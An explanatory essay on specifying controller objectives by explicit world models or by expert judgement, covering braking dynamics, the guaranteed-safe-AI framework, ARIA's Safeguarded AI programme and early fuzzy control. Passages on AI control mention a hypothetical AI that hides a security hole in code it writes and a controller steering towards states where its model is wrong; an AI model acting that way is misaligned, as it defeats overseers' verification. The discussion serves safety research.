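# Specifying objectives without a world model: when expert judgement of behaviour can replace a model of the system

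## Two ways to tell a controller what to do

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions meant to steer it. Examples include a thermostat, a car's emergency braking system, an insulin pump that sets its own dose, and a chatbot that picks replies to a patient. Whoever builds a controller has to decide what counts as doing well, and can do so in two broad ways. The builder can describe how the system responds to each action, separately specify which outcomes are acceptable, and then calculate which actions to take. Or the builder can ask experts which behaviour is good and which is bad, and program or train the controller on their answers. Many real machines combine the two. The open question is when experts' judgements of behaviour can replace an explicit description of the system.

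### States, actions and values

The vocabulary comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns behaviour that gets a high numerical score. The state, s, is everything about the system at a given moment that affects what happens next. An action, a, is something the controller can do. The policy, π, is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

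A dynamics model describes which state follows, or how probably, when the controller takes a given action in a given state. It is written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given state s and action a. Many authors call this a world model, but they use the phrase loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and says that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. The narrow sense, a prediction of what an action leads to, is the one that matters for choosing between the two approaches.

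The reward function, r(s, a), gives a number for how desirable a state or action is in itself, before anyone counts later consequences. Value counts them. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward to expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the controller first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as the benefit of taking a single action and then returning to the policy. If the policy is the best available one, the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so it measures how much a wrong choice reduces the expected sum, including through its later effects.

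The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the dynamics model as the only one of these elements that is optional in a reinforcement learning system, because a program can find a good policy by trial and error instead.

### A car and an obstacle

A car on a dry road is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d ahead. Its brakes can decelerate it at no more than b. The state is the pair (d, v) and the action is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Under full braking the car takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). It can stop in time only if d is at least this distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 8 m/s², the distance is 400/16, or 25 m. At 10 m/s it is 6.25 m and at 30 m/s it is 56.25 m, because it grows with the square of the speed.

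The failure set is the set of states in which the harm has already happened. In this example, the car has reached the obstacle while still moving. The unsafe set is larger and contains every state from which failure is unavoidable, which for this car means every state with d below v²/(2b). A car doing 20 m/s at 24 m from the obstacle may seem fine to its driver, but even under full braking it will hit the obstacle at 4 m/s.

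Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give a general definition: a state is unsafe if no way of controlling the system can guarantee that it stays out of the failure set under the worst disturbance it may meet. Control theorists call the set of unsafe states the "backward reachable tube". The failure set depends only on where the obstacle is, but the unsafe set also depends on the brakes. If b were enormous the two sets would coincide, and as b falls the unsafe set spreads outwards. Qadri and colleagues computed the unsafe set for two simulated vehicles facing the same round obstacle, and it was larger for the vehicle with less than half the other's range of speed and turning control. The edge of such a set can be exact. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal analysis of a published set of safe-distance rules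 for self-driving cars, proves that a collision can follow if two cars start any amount closer than the computed distance.

Qadri and colleagues point out that failure and unsafe sets are related in the way that reward and value are. Suppose the reward for the car is −100 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = 1). At 24 m and 20 m/s, the reward is 0 but the value is −100. At 26 m and the same speed, the car stops with a metre to spare if it brakes at once, but if it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, it reaches 24 m and is certain to crash. Both actions earn a reward of 0 during that tenth of a second, so someone who looked only at the immediate reward could not choose between them, but braking has an advantage of 0 and holding speed has an advantage of −100.

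### The same objective, specified twice

To specify the car's objective by modelling it, an engineer writes down the braking equation and forbids collision. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, work through almost exactly this case. In their design one component drives the car and requests an acceleration, and a separate safety controller passes the request on or overrides it. The safety controller acts only once every T seconds, so it has to ask whether the car could still stop after accelerating as hard as it can, at a rate c, for one whole period:

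d ≥ vT + cT²/2 + (v + cT)²/(2b)

The request goes through if the inequality holds; otherwise, the car brakes with full force. With a period of 0.1 s and c = 2 m/s², the 25 m in the simple example becomes about 27.5 m.

The engineer who writes this inequality has to know b, T and c, trust the sensors that supply d and v, and be right that the obstacle will stay where it is. A different assumption about the obstacle changes the formula. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) allows the obstacle to approach at a speed of up to V, which adds Vv/b to the required gap. For the car at 20 m/s, a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s adds 3.75 m. The requirement is still that the distance stay above zero. The engineer needs no view about good driving except that collisions are bad, so a car that satisfies the inequality may still frighten its passengers.

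To specify the objective by judgement, the engineer records many approaches to obstacles, noting the speed and gap at which the driver began to brake, and asks experienced drivers to label each approach good or bad. A program then fits a boundary between the two groups. Nobody has to know b, because the drivers only have to recognise a bad approach. Their labels can also reflect things the engineer never thought to write down, such as braking that was late but barely sufficient.

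Someone still has to decide which approaches to show the drivers, what to measure, and what shape of boundary to fit. The choice of shape can bring in knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose the labels are perfect and cover speeds of 10 and 20 m/s. A straight line through the two correct distances, 6.25 m and 25 m, gives 43.75 m at 30 m/s, where the car needs 56.25 m. An engineer who knew from the dynamics that braking distance grows with the square of speed would not have chosen a straight line.

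### The forms that judgement takes

Expert judgement here means a practitioner's verdict that an action or a stretch of behaviour is good or bad. "Good" and "bad" are the crudest labels an expert can give. The expert can express the verdict as a rule, a rating, a comparison or a demonstration.

A rule covers many situations at once. For example, a driving instructor might say that the gap to the car ahead, in metres, should never fall below twice the speed in metres per second. Anyone can read the rule and argue with it. But the instructor has to put the skill into words, and many skills are hard to describe.

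Experts who rate behaviour have to put less into words. Waymo, a driverless-car company, uses ratings for situations too rare and odd for standard measures, such as a flock of birds on the road, where computing a collision rate would require someone to annotate where every bird was and where it went next. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 clips of such situations. For each clip in the portions set aside for evaluation, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for the car. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, though raters may deduct more when there are several faults. To turn these scores into an objective for a controller that may choose a different path, Xu and colleagues extend them to nearby paths. At higher speeds, a new path that lies within 1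 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise of a rated path after three seconds receives that path's score, and beyond those limits the score decays to a floor of 4.

These raters could step through the clip and check each path against what the other road users did next, so the recorded future partly took the place of a dynamics model. It was an imperfect substitute because real drivers might have reacted to a different path. A rating that an expert gives before anything has happened is a different kind of evidence, because the expert must predict what will happen.

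In a comparison, the expert says only which of two stretches of behaviour is better, without using a scale. For *DriveCritic* (2025), an annotator with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving judged pairs of paths, many from scenes where a formula and human drivers tend to disagree. In one typical scene, the human driver had slowed down for a good reason but got a lower score from the formula for lack of progress. A comparison does not show whether both options were very bad. It is also unclear what quantity people compare. Most algorithms assume that it is the sum of rewards along each stretch, but Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that it is closer to the sum of advantages.

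With demonstrations, the expert does the task instead of judging behaviour. The learner copies the expert's actions or tries to infer what the expert was avoiding. Qadri and colleagues give the example of a person driving through a forest without hitting a tree. The short cuts the driver doesn't take are clues to what is forbidden. This method requires an expert who can perform the task, and some people who can judge it well cannot do it. A record of good driving also contains no crashes to learn from.

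### Three meanings of "without a world model"

A dynamics model can be used to state the objective, find the policy, or check the policy afterwards, so people who say they specified an objective without a world model may mean any of three things.

"Do not hit the obstacle" states an objective without any dynamics, whereas "Do not let the gap fall below v²/(2b)" includes the dynamics in the objective. The drivers' labels also state an objective without an equation.

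Finding a policy is a separate job from specifying the objective. With a model of the system, a program can plan by predicting what each action would lead to, or it can practise in simulation; Zhu describes both uses. Without a model, it can learn by trial and error on the real system, which for a car means real collisions. These methods don't depend on where the objective came from, so a program can pursue a plain collision penalty with no model, or experts' ratings inside a very detailed simulator. Waymo's rating scheme mixes expert ratings with a model, since the raters saw candidate paths generated by a machine learning model that took in the predicted behaviour of other road users.

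The third job is checking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) separate a world model, which describes how an AI system affects the world, from a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable. They argue that without the world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, an engineer can prove from the code alone that the car's computer will command full braking whenever the sensors report 20 m/s and a gap under 30 m. The engineer needs the braking equation to prove that the car will then stop in time.

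A check of this kind can use a model even when nothing else in the design does. In Selvaraj and colleagues' design, the component that drives the car is a black box, so it could be a policy trained entirely on experts' ratings. The proof covers only the safety controller between that component and the brakes. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies similar reasoning to neural-network control of a car that follows another. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as any car could, and that the car behind brakes only as hard as its brakes are guaranteed to allow.

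The proof is only as reliable as the model behind it. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote a deliberately faulty safety controller, which tested only whether one more period of acceleration would carry the car into the obstacle, so it guarded against the failure set but not the unsafe set. In their example, the car starts at rest 1 m from the obstacle, accelerates for a second, and ends up 10 cm away at 1.8 m/s, when it needs over half a metre to stop. The theorem prover still certified that the car would never pass the obstacle. The fault lay in a plausible-sounding assumption about the surroundings, which excluded every obstacle too close to stop for. As a result, whenever the car came too close, the obstacle in the model had to move away.

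When builders leave out the model in all three places, the assumptions it would have contained remain. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that these assumptions are then implicit in the training data and in the builders' implementation of the system, where they are harder to inspect.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends on several questions that the braking example raises but doesn't answer. When a driver calls an approach bad, does that judgement already account for braking distance, as Qadri and colleagues' proof about what safe demonstrations reveal would suggest, or does someone still have to supply it? Are experienced drivers right about which approaches end badly, and how would they have found out? Do their labels still hold on a wet road, or once a program searches for whatever behaviour scores highest? How much can anyone guarantee about a controller built on these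 judgements alone? Is an engineer's mistake about b or a driver's mistake about a gap more likely in a given field, and which would be noticed before it did any harm?

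## The case for modelling the system first

Engineers have to satisfy a regulator that an aircraft, nuclear power station or medical device is safe before anyone relies on it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same requirement for AI systems that could do comparable damage, and they argue that showing such a system is safe requires an explicit model of the world. Their paper is the fullest statement of the case for modelling first. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent researchers in AI, and specialists in proving software correct.

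Advocates of modelling the system first cite bridge building as one precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The rate is now below 0.4% per decade, and these advocates credit the drop to a deeper theory of civil engineering. Better steel and regular inspections presumably also helped. Still, nobody today would open a bridge merely because experienced builders thought it looked sound.

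### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Their framework, "guaranteed safe AI", adds a verifier to the world model and the safety specification. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. This guarantee can be a proof that a violation never happens, an upper bound on its probability, or a weaker form, an estimate of that bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. The model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

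The main argument for including a world model is that a specification needs one to refer to outcomes. As the braking example showed, a proof about the car's software alone covers only the relation between inputs and outputs. It can't show that the car never hits anything, because the same output can have different outcomes. Full braking stops the car on a dry road but may not on ice. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) accepts that input-output proofs can establish some useful properties, such as a network's resistance to maliciously altered inputs, but says they can't establish any physical kind of safety.

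The difficulty is greater for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

This argument concerns what anyone can prove about a controller and leaves open how well the controller performs. A car trained on drivers' labels might brake correctly every time, even if nobody could prove that it would. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept any method of building the controller, provided that a verifier can check the controller against the model.

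Testing is the obvious alternative to proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to sharing the road with them.

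A model of the system may also be easier to specify correctly than good behaviour. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play well. In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a defender of the approach imagines a chess program that must not lose within n moves. Human testers playing against it may miss a way to win, whereas a verifier that has the rules can in principle check every line of play. Even if a program has learned the rules from data, one can measure how often it gets them wrong.

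The extent of this advantage depends on the field. Dalrymple and colleagues call it an empirical question whether a readable model or a readable policy is easier to build. Medicine has cases that look like the reverse of chess. The policy "send anyone with crushing chest pain to hospital" takes one line, while a model of the heart takes far more.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Applied to the braking car, their levels look like this:

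| Level | World model | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Drivers' labels and a boundary that fits them |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | A neural network that predicts where everything on the road will be next |
| 2 | A learned generator of many candidate causal models, which people test against models that scientists have proposed | A program that weighs thousands of possible braking laws and gives v²/(2b) a high probability |
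| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The braking equation, with a range for b that brake engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | A braking law derived from the mechanics of tyres, discs and road |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software commands full braking whenever the sensors report a short gap |

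Level 2 is meant to address a known weakness of machine learning. Trained models often assign high confidence to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. A program that keeps many candidate theories, each weighted by its probability given the data, can at least detect when their predictions differ. Level 4 is very ambitious, mainly because it would require so much computation.

Neither end of the scale uses a model. At level 0, the safety of the car depends on assumptions that nobody has written down. Level 5 needs no assumptions, because a property must hold in every possible world, but few interesting properties do. "No collisions" fails in a world where boulders drop onto the road without warning, for example. The properties that qualify are mostly facts about the system's own outputs. One design can mix levels, with a stricter model of its sensors than of its passengers.

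Experts still have work to do at the higher levels, but it is different work. At level 3 they judge equations rather than the quality of the driving. Drivers who could recognise a bad approach may not be able to spot a wrong friction coefficient.

A second scale ranks safety specifications from 0 to 7. Level 0 is no specification, and level 1 is a pool of human judges who evaluate the system's safety. Level 2 is instructions in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and level 3 is hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want in every context.

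Dalrymple and colleagues don't argue separately for ranking judges so low, but they give some reasons when they discuss reward learning, which turns human judgements into a reward function. Several reward functions can usually explain the same judgements, however many one collects. The learned function is hard to interpret. And a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure.

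These are good reasons to distrust a score learned from judgements, but they don't show that every formula is better than every panel. In *DriveCritic*, a hand-written formula penalised a driver who had slowed for a good reason, and an experienced annotator could see the mistake. The scale ranks types of specification by what they would deliver if they succeeded, so we can't use it to choose between two imperfect ones.

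Human judgement is also used in level 4 specifications, which combine formal logic for the overall structure with neural networks for concepts that are hard to define. An engineer could write "never frighten a passenger" and use a network trained on passengers' ratings to classify what counts as frightening. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one might even define harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. Those people would judge the result of an action, as predicted by the world model, rather than the action itself.

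Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. The lower levels consist of tests and automated searches for failures. At level 8, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider the minimum for a strong guarantee, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. Level 9 gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read.

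### How model error weakens a guarantee

A proof about a model carries over to the world only as far as the model is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the model, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. It is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right there, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε as well, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². Over all n steps the probability is at least

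(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is right throughout, the proof covers what actually happens, and the specification holds. The figure is a minimum because luck may still prevent harm when the model is wrong somewhere and the proof no longer applies.

For n = 1,000 steps, a model that is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) gives a guarantee of only about 0.37, while ε = 0.000001 gives 0.999. The safety controller in the braking example acted every tenth of a second, so it would take 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. An hour of driving is 36,000 steps, over which even ε = 0.000001 gives only about 0.965.

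The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, whatever happened in the earlier ones. If ε is only each step's overall chance of error, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is still 0.999 in the second case but zero in the first.

Someone also has to find out what ε is. Three million consecutive steps without an error would support ε = 0.000001 with 95% confidence, if the steps were independent samples of the conditions in which the car will drive. That is 83 hours at ten steps a second, but each step is nearly the same as the one before, so the test would have to be much longer. No amount of driving on dry roads would limit ε on ice. A controller that searches hard for high scores may also steer towards states in which the model is wrong.

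An engineer can lower ε by making the model vaguer, which makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the car less useful. Suppose the engineer assumes that the brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² instead of at least 8. Fewer real cars fall outside the model, but the controller must allow about 33 m to stop from 20 m/s, up from 25 m. At 4 m/s², it must allow 50 m.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two further remedies. The first is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval, which keeps n small. This helps only if the new check uses something learned in the meantime, because otherwise the risks of the separate periods combine to the same total. The second is to monitor whether events match the model's predictions and hand over to a simpler backup controller when they don't. A car in traffic needs the backup because switching the controller off at 20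 m/s is not safe.

### The objection that the world is too complex

A car and an obstacle are easy to model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the wider world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle, for instance because tiny differences in a chaotic system grow into large ones. They accept that nobody may be able to write an adequate model by hand for systems that deal directly with people, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, and there is little reason to expect it to be readable.

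They model people nondeterministically. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks that the system stays safe whichever of them happens. The allowance for an approaching pedestrian in the braking example works this way, since it assumes only a maximum speed. For the car at 20 m/s, a walker added 3.75 m to the required gap, and a runner at 5 m/s adds 12.5 m. An oncoming car that might swerve into the lane at 20 m/s adds 50 m, for a total of 75 m, and no driver on an ordinary two-way road can stay that far from every oncoming car. The method works when people's possible actions have limited consequences, but otherwise the system may have no safe action available.

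Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that a model can include an estimate of its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. The calculation with ε does this. It is useful because it avoids overstating the guarantee, but a guarantee of 0.37 would not persuade a regulator to let the car on the road.

They add that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems can exist, so can sufficiently accurate models of the world. This seems to me the weakest of the replies, or at least the one that proves least.

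An accurate world model might exist only inside the AI system, where no one can audit it. The AI system could also do great damage without predicting the world well, since wrecking a power grid takes less foresight than guaranteeing that it stays up.

Their last reply is that the objection applies to every approach, since any way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can model a system well enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This reply succeeds when the goal is a guarantee, because training a car on drivers' labels leaves the assumptions unstated without removing the complexity. But explicit assumptions aren't necessarily more accurate. Experienced drivers may allow for worn tyres and wet leaves that no engineer put in the equation, so a builder who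 can't have a guarantee may reasonably prefer a car trained on their labels if it drives better.

### Caution and paralysis

Critics in the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper questioned how useful the approach would be. One gave the example of an AI system that writes software and might hide a security hole that nobody else knows about. The world model would have to distinguish such code from safe code. If it could not, a cautious verifier would have to reject both, and "we'd never be able to run any code". The critic thought that telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. The critic had the same worry about Bengio's proposal to keep many candidate models and act only when they agree on safety: "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

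A defender replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Many models that differ in detail can also make the same predictions about what matters, just as someone can be nearly sure that an unseen building has a door without knowing its floor plan. The critic answered that engineers can already check those cases with ordinary tools, and that a variable such as harm to people can depend on almost anything.

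The defender has the stronger case for narrow specifications, and the critic's own example now helps to show why. A verifier doesn't need the intelligence to spot a hidden flaw if it can demand a proof that there is none. Finding such a proof is hard, but a small and simple program can check it. The search used to be the obstacle. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years.

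The critic is right about broad specifications. A program can have none of the listed flaws and still do harm by working exactly as its author intended. To rule out such harm, the verifier needs a model of how the program's outputs affect people. If that model is vague, the verifier will reject nearly every program.

The wording of a specification can make a controller more likely to do nothing. Dalrymple gives the example of a limit on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A controller that does nothing meets this limit. The specification must therefore also require the task to succeed, and Dalrymple's plan includes such a requirement. The plan also called for a learned controller, at least in simulation, that had a verified safety bound and outperformed controllers without one. Achieving this would have been direct evidence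 against the charge of paralysis.

### What ARIA planned and what it funds

The plan was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. AI models would help human experts write the world model, and the experts would audit it. The programme aimed for levels 2 to 4 on the scale of world models. Possible demonstrations included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials.

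Dalrymple's criteria for choosing fields already made some allowance for the complexity objection. Scientists had to understand the field well in principle and be able to measure it in enough detail, and its behaviour could not depend too sensitively on starting conditions. An electricity grid plausibly meets these conditions despite its complexity, but a conversation between a chatbot and a distressed patient would struggle to meet any of them.

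In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, developers had by then made high-risk models openly available.

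Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, now directs the programme. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million went to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The programme also supports mathematical research on languages for world models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of these projects as closed and others as continuing, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world". The projects develop ways to write models down, but building an accurate model of a hospital or a market would take further work.

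ARIA's largest new commitment is £22 million for eight software and hardware cybersecurity projects, with targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. Some earlier work on physical systems is running to its scheduled end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used their knowledge to build mathematical models of the processes rather than to rate behaviour.

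Cybersecurity suits the method because the relevant world is small. In its call for proposals, ARIA describes the field as "sending bits through wires", where the possible attacks are limited and people can in principle describe them completely. ARIA leaves out deception of staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. It cites an estimate that attacks which don't rely on deception or compromised suppliers account for only 30–40% of the total cost.

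Even inside that boundary, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of things an attacker can do may omit a real route, so it planned for an independent team of experts to attack each system. In every eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers work for one, and the last week is for reviewing the results and the next target. The attackers' job is to notice what the model left out, because there is no proof procedure for doing so.

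ARIA attributed the shift to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks, and Dalrymple added that results come back faster in information technology. The shift therefore doesn't show that modelling the wider world failed, but it does postpone the hardest test of the programme's original claim. Proofs about code have become easy to produce much sooner than trustworthy models of people or institutions. Ammann expects that, as proofs multiply, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

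Ammann leaves epidemics, ecosystems and the economy for later, with the more modest aim of making scientific models easier to inspect and combine, without certifying a machine to act on them alone. For these systems, the check may have to move "from correctness to consistency". An epidemic model whose parts agree with one another can still be wrong about how people will respond to a lockdown, and consistency alone gives no value of ε from which to calculate a guarantee.

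## The case for capturing expert judgement directly

Engineers sometimes have to control a system before anyone can model it well. Cement makers were in this position in the 1960s. A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute while a flame heats limestone, clay and sand into clinker, the lumps that mills grind into cement. The first attempts to control kilns by computer used mathematical models. In their patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, Ostergaard and Gadeberg (1990) call the results "rather disappointing", and none of those systems went on sale.

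UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), by an engineer at the kiln maker F.L. Smidth, gives some of the reasons a cement kiln is hard to model. Heat transfer inside the kiln's rotating tube is difficult to describe in equations. Instruments can't reach the hottest part, and its condition shows up in the clinker only after a long delay. Skilled operators still ran kilns by watching on a television screen whether the clinker slid along as a solid cake or turned over steadily, and by following the trend in the force needed to turn the tube.

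If someone already controls a system well but nobody can write down how it works, building a model first seems unnecessary. Control engineers acted on this idea in the 1970s by programming operators' verbal rules into controllers, a method called fuzzy control. Some AI researchers now propose something similar for cases where nobody can write rules for good behaviour. They would train the AI system on an overseer's approval of each action. The overseer may be a person, a group or another AI system.

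### Rules for a steam engine

Fuzzy control began with a model steam engine. Assilian's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary College in London, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, describes this work with Abe Mamdani. A computer had to hold the boiler pressure and engine speed at set targets by adjusting the heat under the boiler and the throttle opening.

The original plan was for a program to learn from a person at the controls, but it learned slowly and badly. The human teachers got tired and their choices became erratic, but Assilian thought it mattered more that operators think of a control policy in words and have trouble turning it into numbers. So the operator stated the policy in words, and the computer translated it into numbers.

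The translation relied on fuzzy sets, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. A pressure can belong to a fuzzy set called "high" to any degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either includes it or doesn't. Every ten seconds the computer read the errors in pressure and speed (each measurement minus its target) and how much each error had changed. It put each of these four values on a scale from −6 to +6. Tables that Assilian had filled in by judgement then gave the degree to which a value counted as, say, "positive big" or "positive medium".

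The first controller had 22 if-then rules, half for the heat and half for the throttle. Each rule specified how much to adjust the heat or throttle for a given error and change in error, without using an equation for the boiler.

### One ten-second step

Suppose that the pressure is well above its target but already falling, with an error of +5 and a change of −3. Only two of the heat rules apply:

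- If the error is positive big or positive medium, and the change is negative small, make a medium cut in the heat.
- If the error is positive big, and the change is neither negative big nor negative medium, make a big cut.

The computer first fuzzifies the inputs, which means it looks up how well each word describes them. An error of +5 is "positive big" to degree 0.8 and "positive medium" to degree 0.7. A change of −3 is "negative small" and "negative medium" to degree 0.7 each, and "negative big" to degree 0.1.

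Next it fires the rules, working out how far the conditions of each one hold. "Or" takes the larger of two degrees, "and" takes the smaller, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1:

medium cut: min(max(0.8, 0.7), 0.7) = 0.7

big cut: min(0.8, 1 − max(0.1, 0.7)) = 0.3

"Medium cut" and "big cut" are fuzzy sets too, spread over the possible changes in heat, which run from −7 to +7 steps. The computer caps each set at the strength of its rule, and combines the two by taking the larger value at every step:

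| Change in heat (steps) | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium cut, capped at 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Big cut, capped at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The heater needs a single number, so the last stage is to defuzzify the result. Assilian used the highest point, or the middle if the top was flat. Here the top is flat from −5 to −3, so the computer cuts the heat by 4 steps. If the pressure had been steady instead of falling, only the second rule would have applied, and the cut would have been 6 or 7 steps. Nobody has to specify how much a step of heat changes the pressure.

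### How well the rules worked

On the first attempt, the pressure rose smoothly and then drifted around its target. The computer had logged which rules produced each action, so the cause was easy to trace. One rule left the heat unchanged whenever the pressure was near the target and moving slowly, even if it was moving away. Assilian changed three heat rules, added four, and deleted two throttle rules that had kept the speed stuck just off its target. The second version controlled both pressure and speed well.

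The thesis also includes a conventional controller designed from a mathematical model of the same engine. Comparing it with the controller built from verbal rules, Assilian judged that "a choice between the two is difficult". The learning controllers did worse than either. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, say the verbal rules turned out "far better than expected".

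A controller can work without equations, but it is less clear that its designer could have built it without them. The rules in the computer came from Assilian, who acted as the operator. Assilian had already run a long series of tests on the engine to model it, and says this experience helped later. Assilian also thought it obvious that an operator's rules rest on some model of the system, though probably not an accurate one. An ordinary controller did just as well, so the steam engine example is not evidence that rules succeed where models fail.

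One variant copied train drivers' habit of letting the pressure build before opening the throttle. As the new rules required, the engine's speed stayed low until the pressure had risen. Assilian had expected this to make the pressure rise faster, but it didn't, because the heater was already at full power and a slow engine uses little steam anyway. The computer had carried out the expert's policy exactly, although the expert was wrong about what it would achieve.

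### Steelworks and cement kilns

Industry soon tried the method. *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976), the proceedings of a London workshop, includes a trial at a British Steel plant that prepared iron ore for blast furnaces. The fuzzy controller set how much water to add to the raw mix, which has to let air through evenly. It reduced the variation in the mix by 40% compared with manual control. A conventional controller with two adjustable terms achieved 33% in a similar trial, though its results ranged from 20% to 40%. When the engineers repeated the fuzzy trial, they got a 23% reduction, then 38% after some tuning.

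These ranges overlap almost completely. Lee (1990) says in a survey of the field, *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems*, that experience shows that fuzzy controllers are superior to conventional ones, but the steam engine and steel plant results show at most that the two perform equally well.

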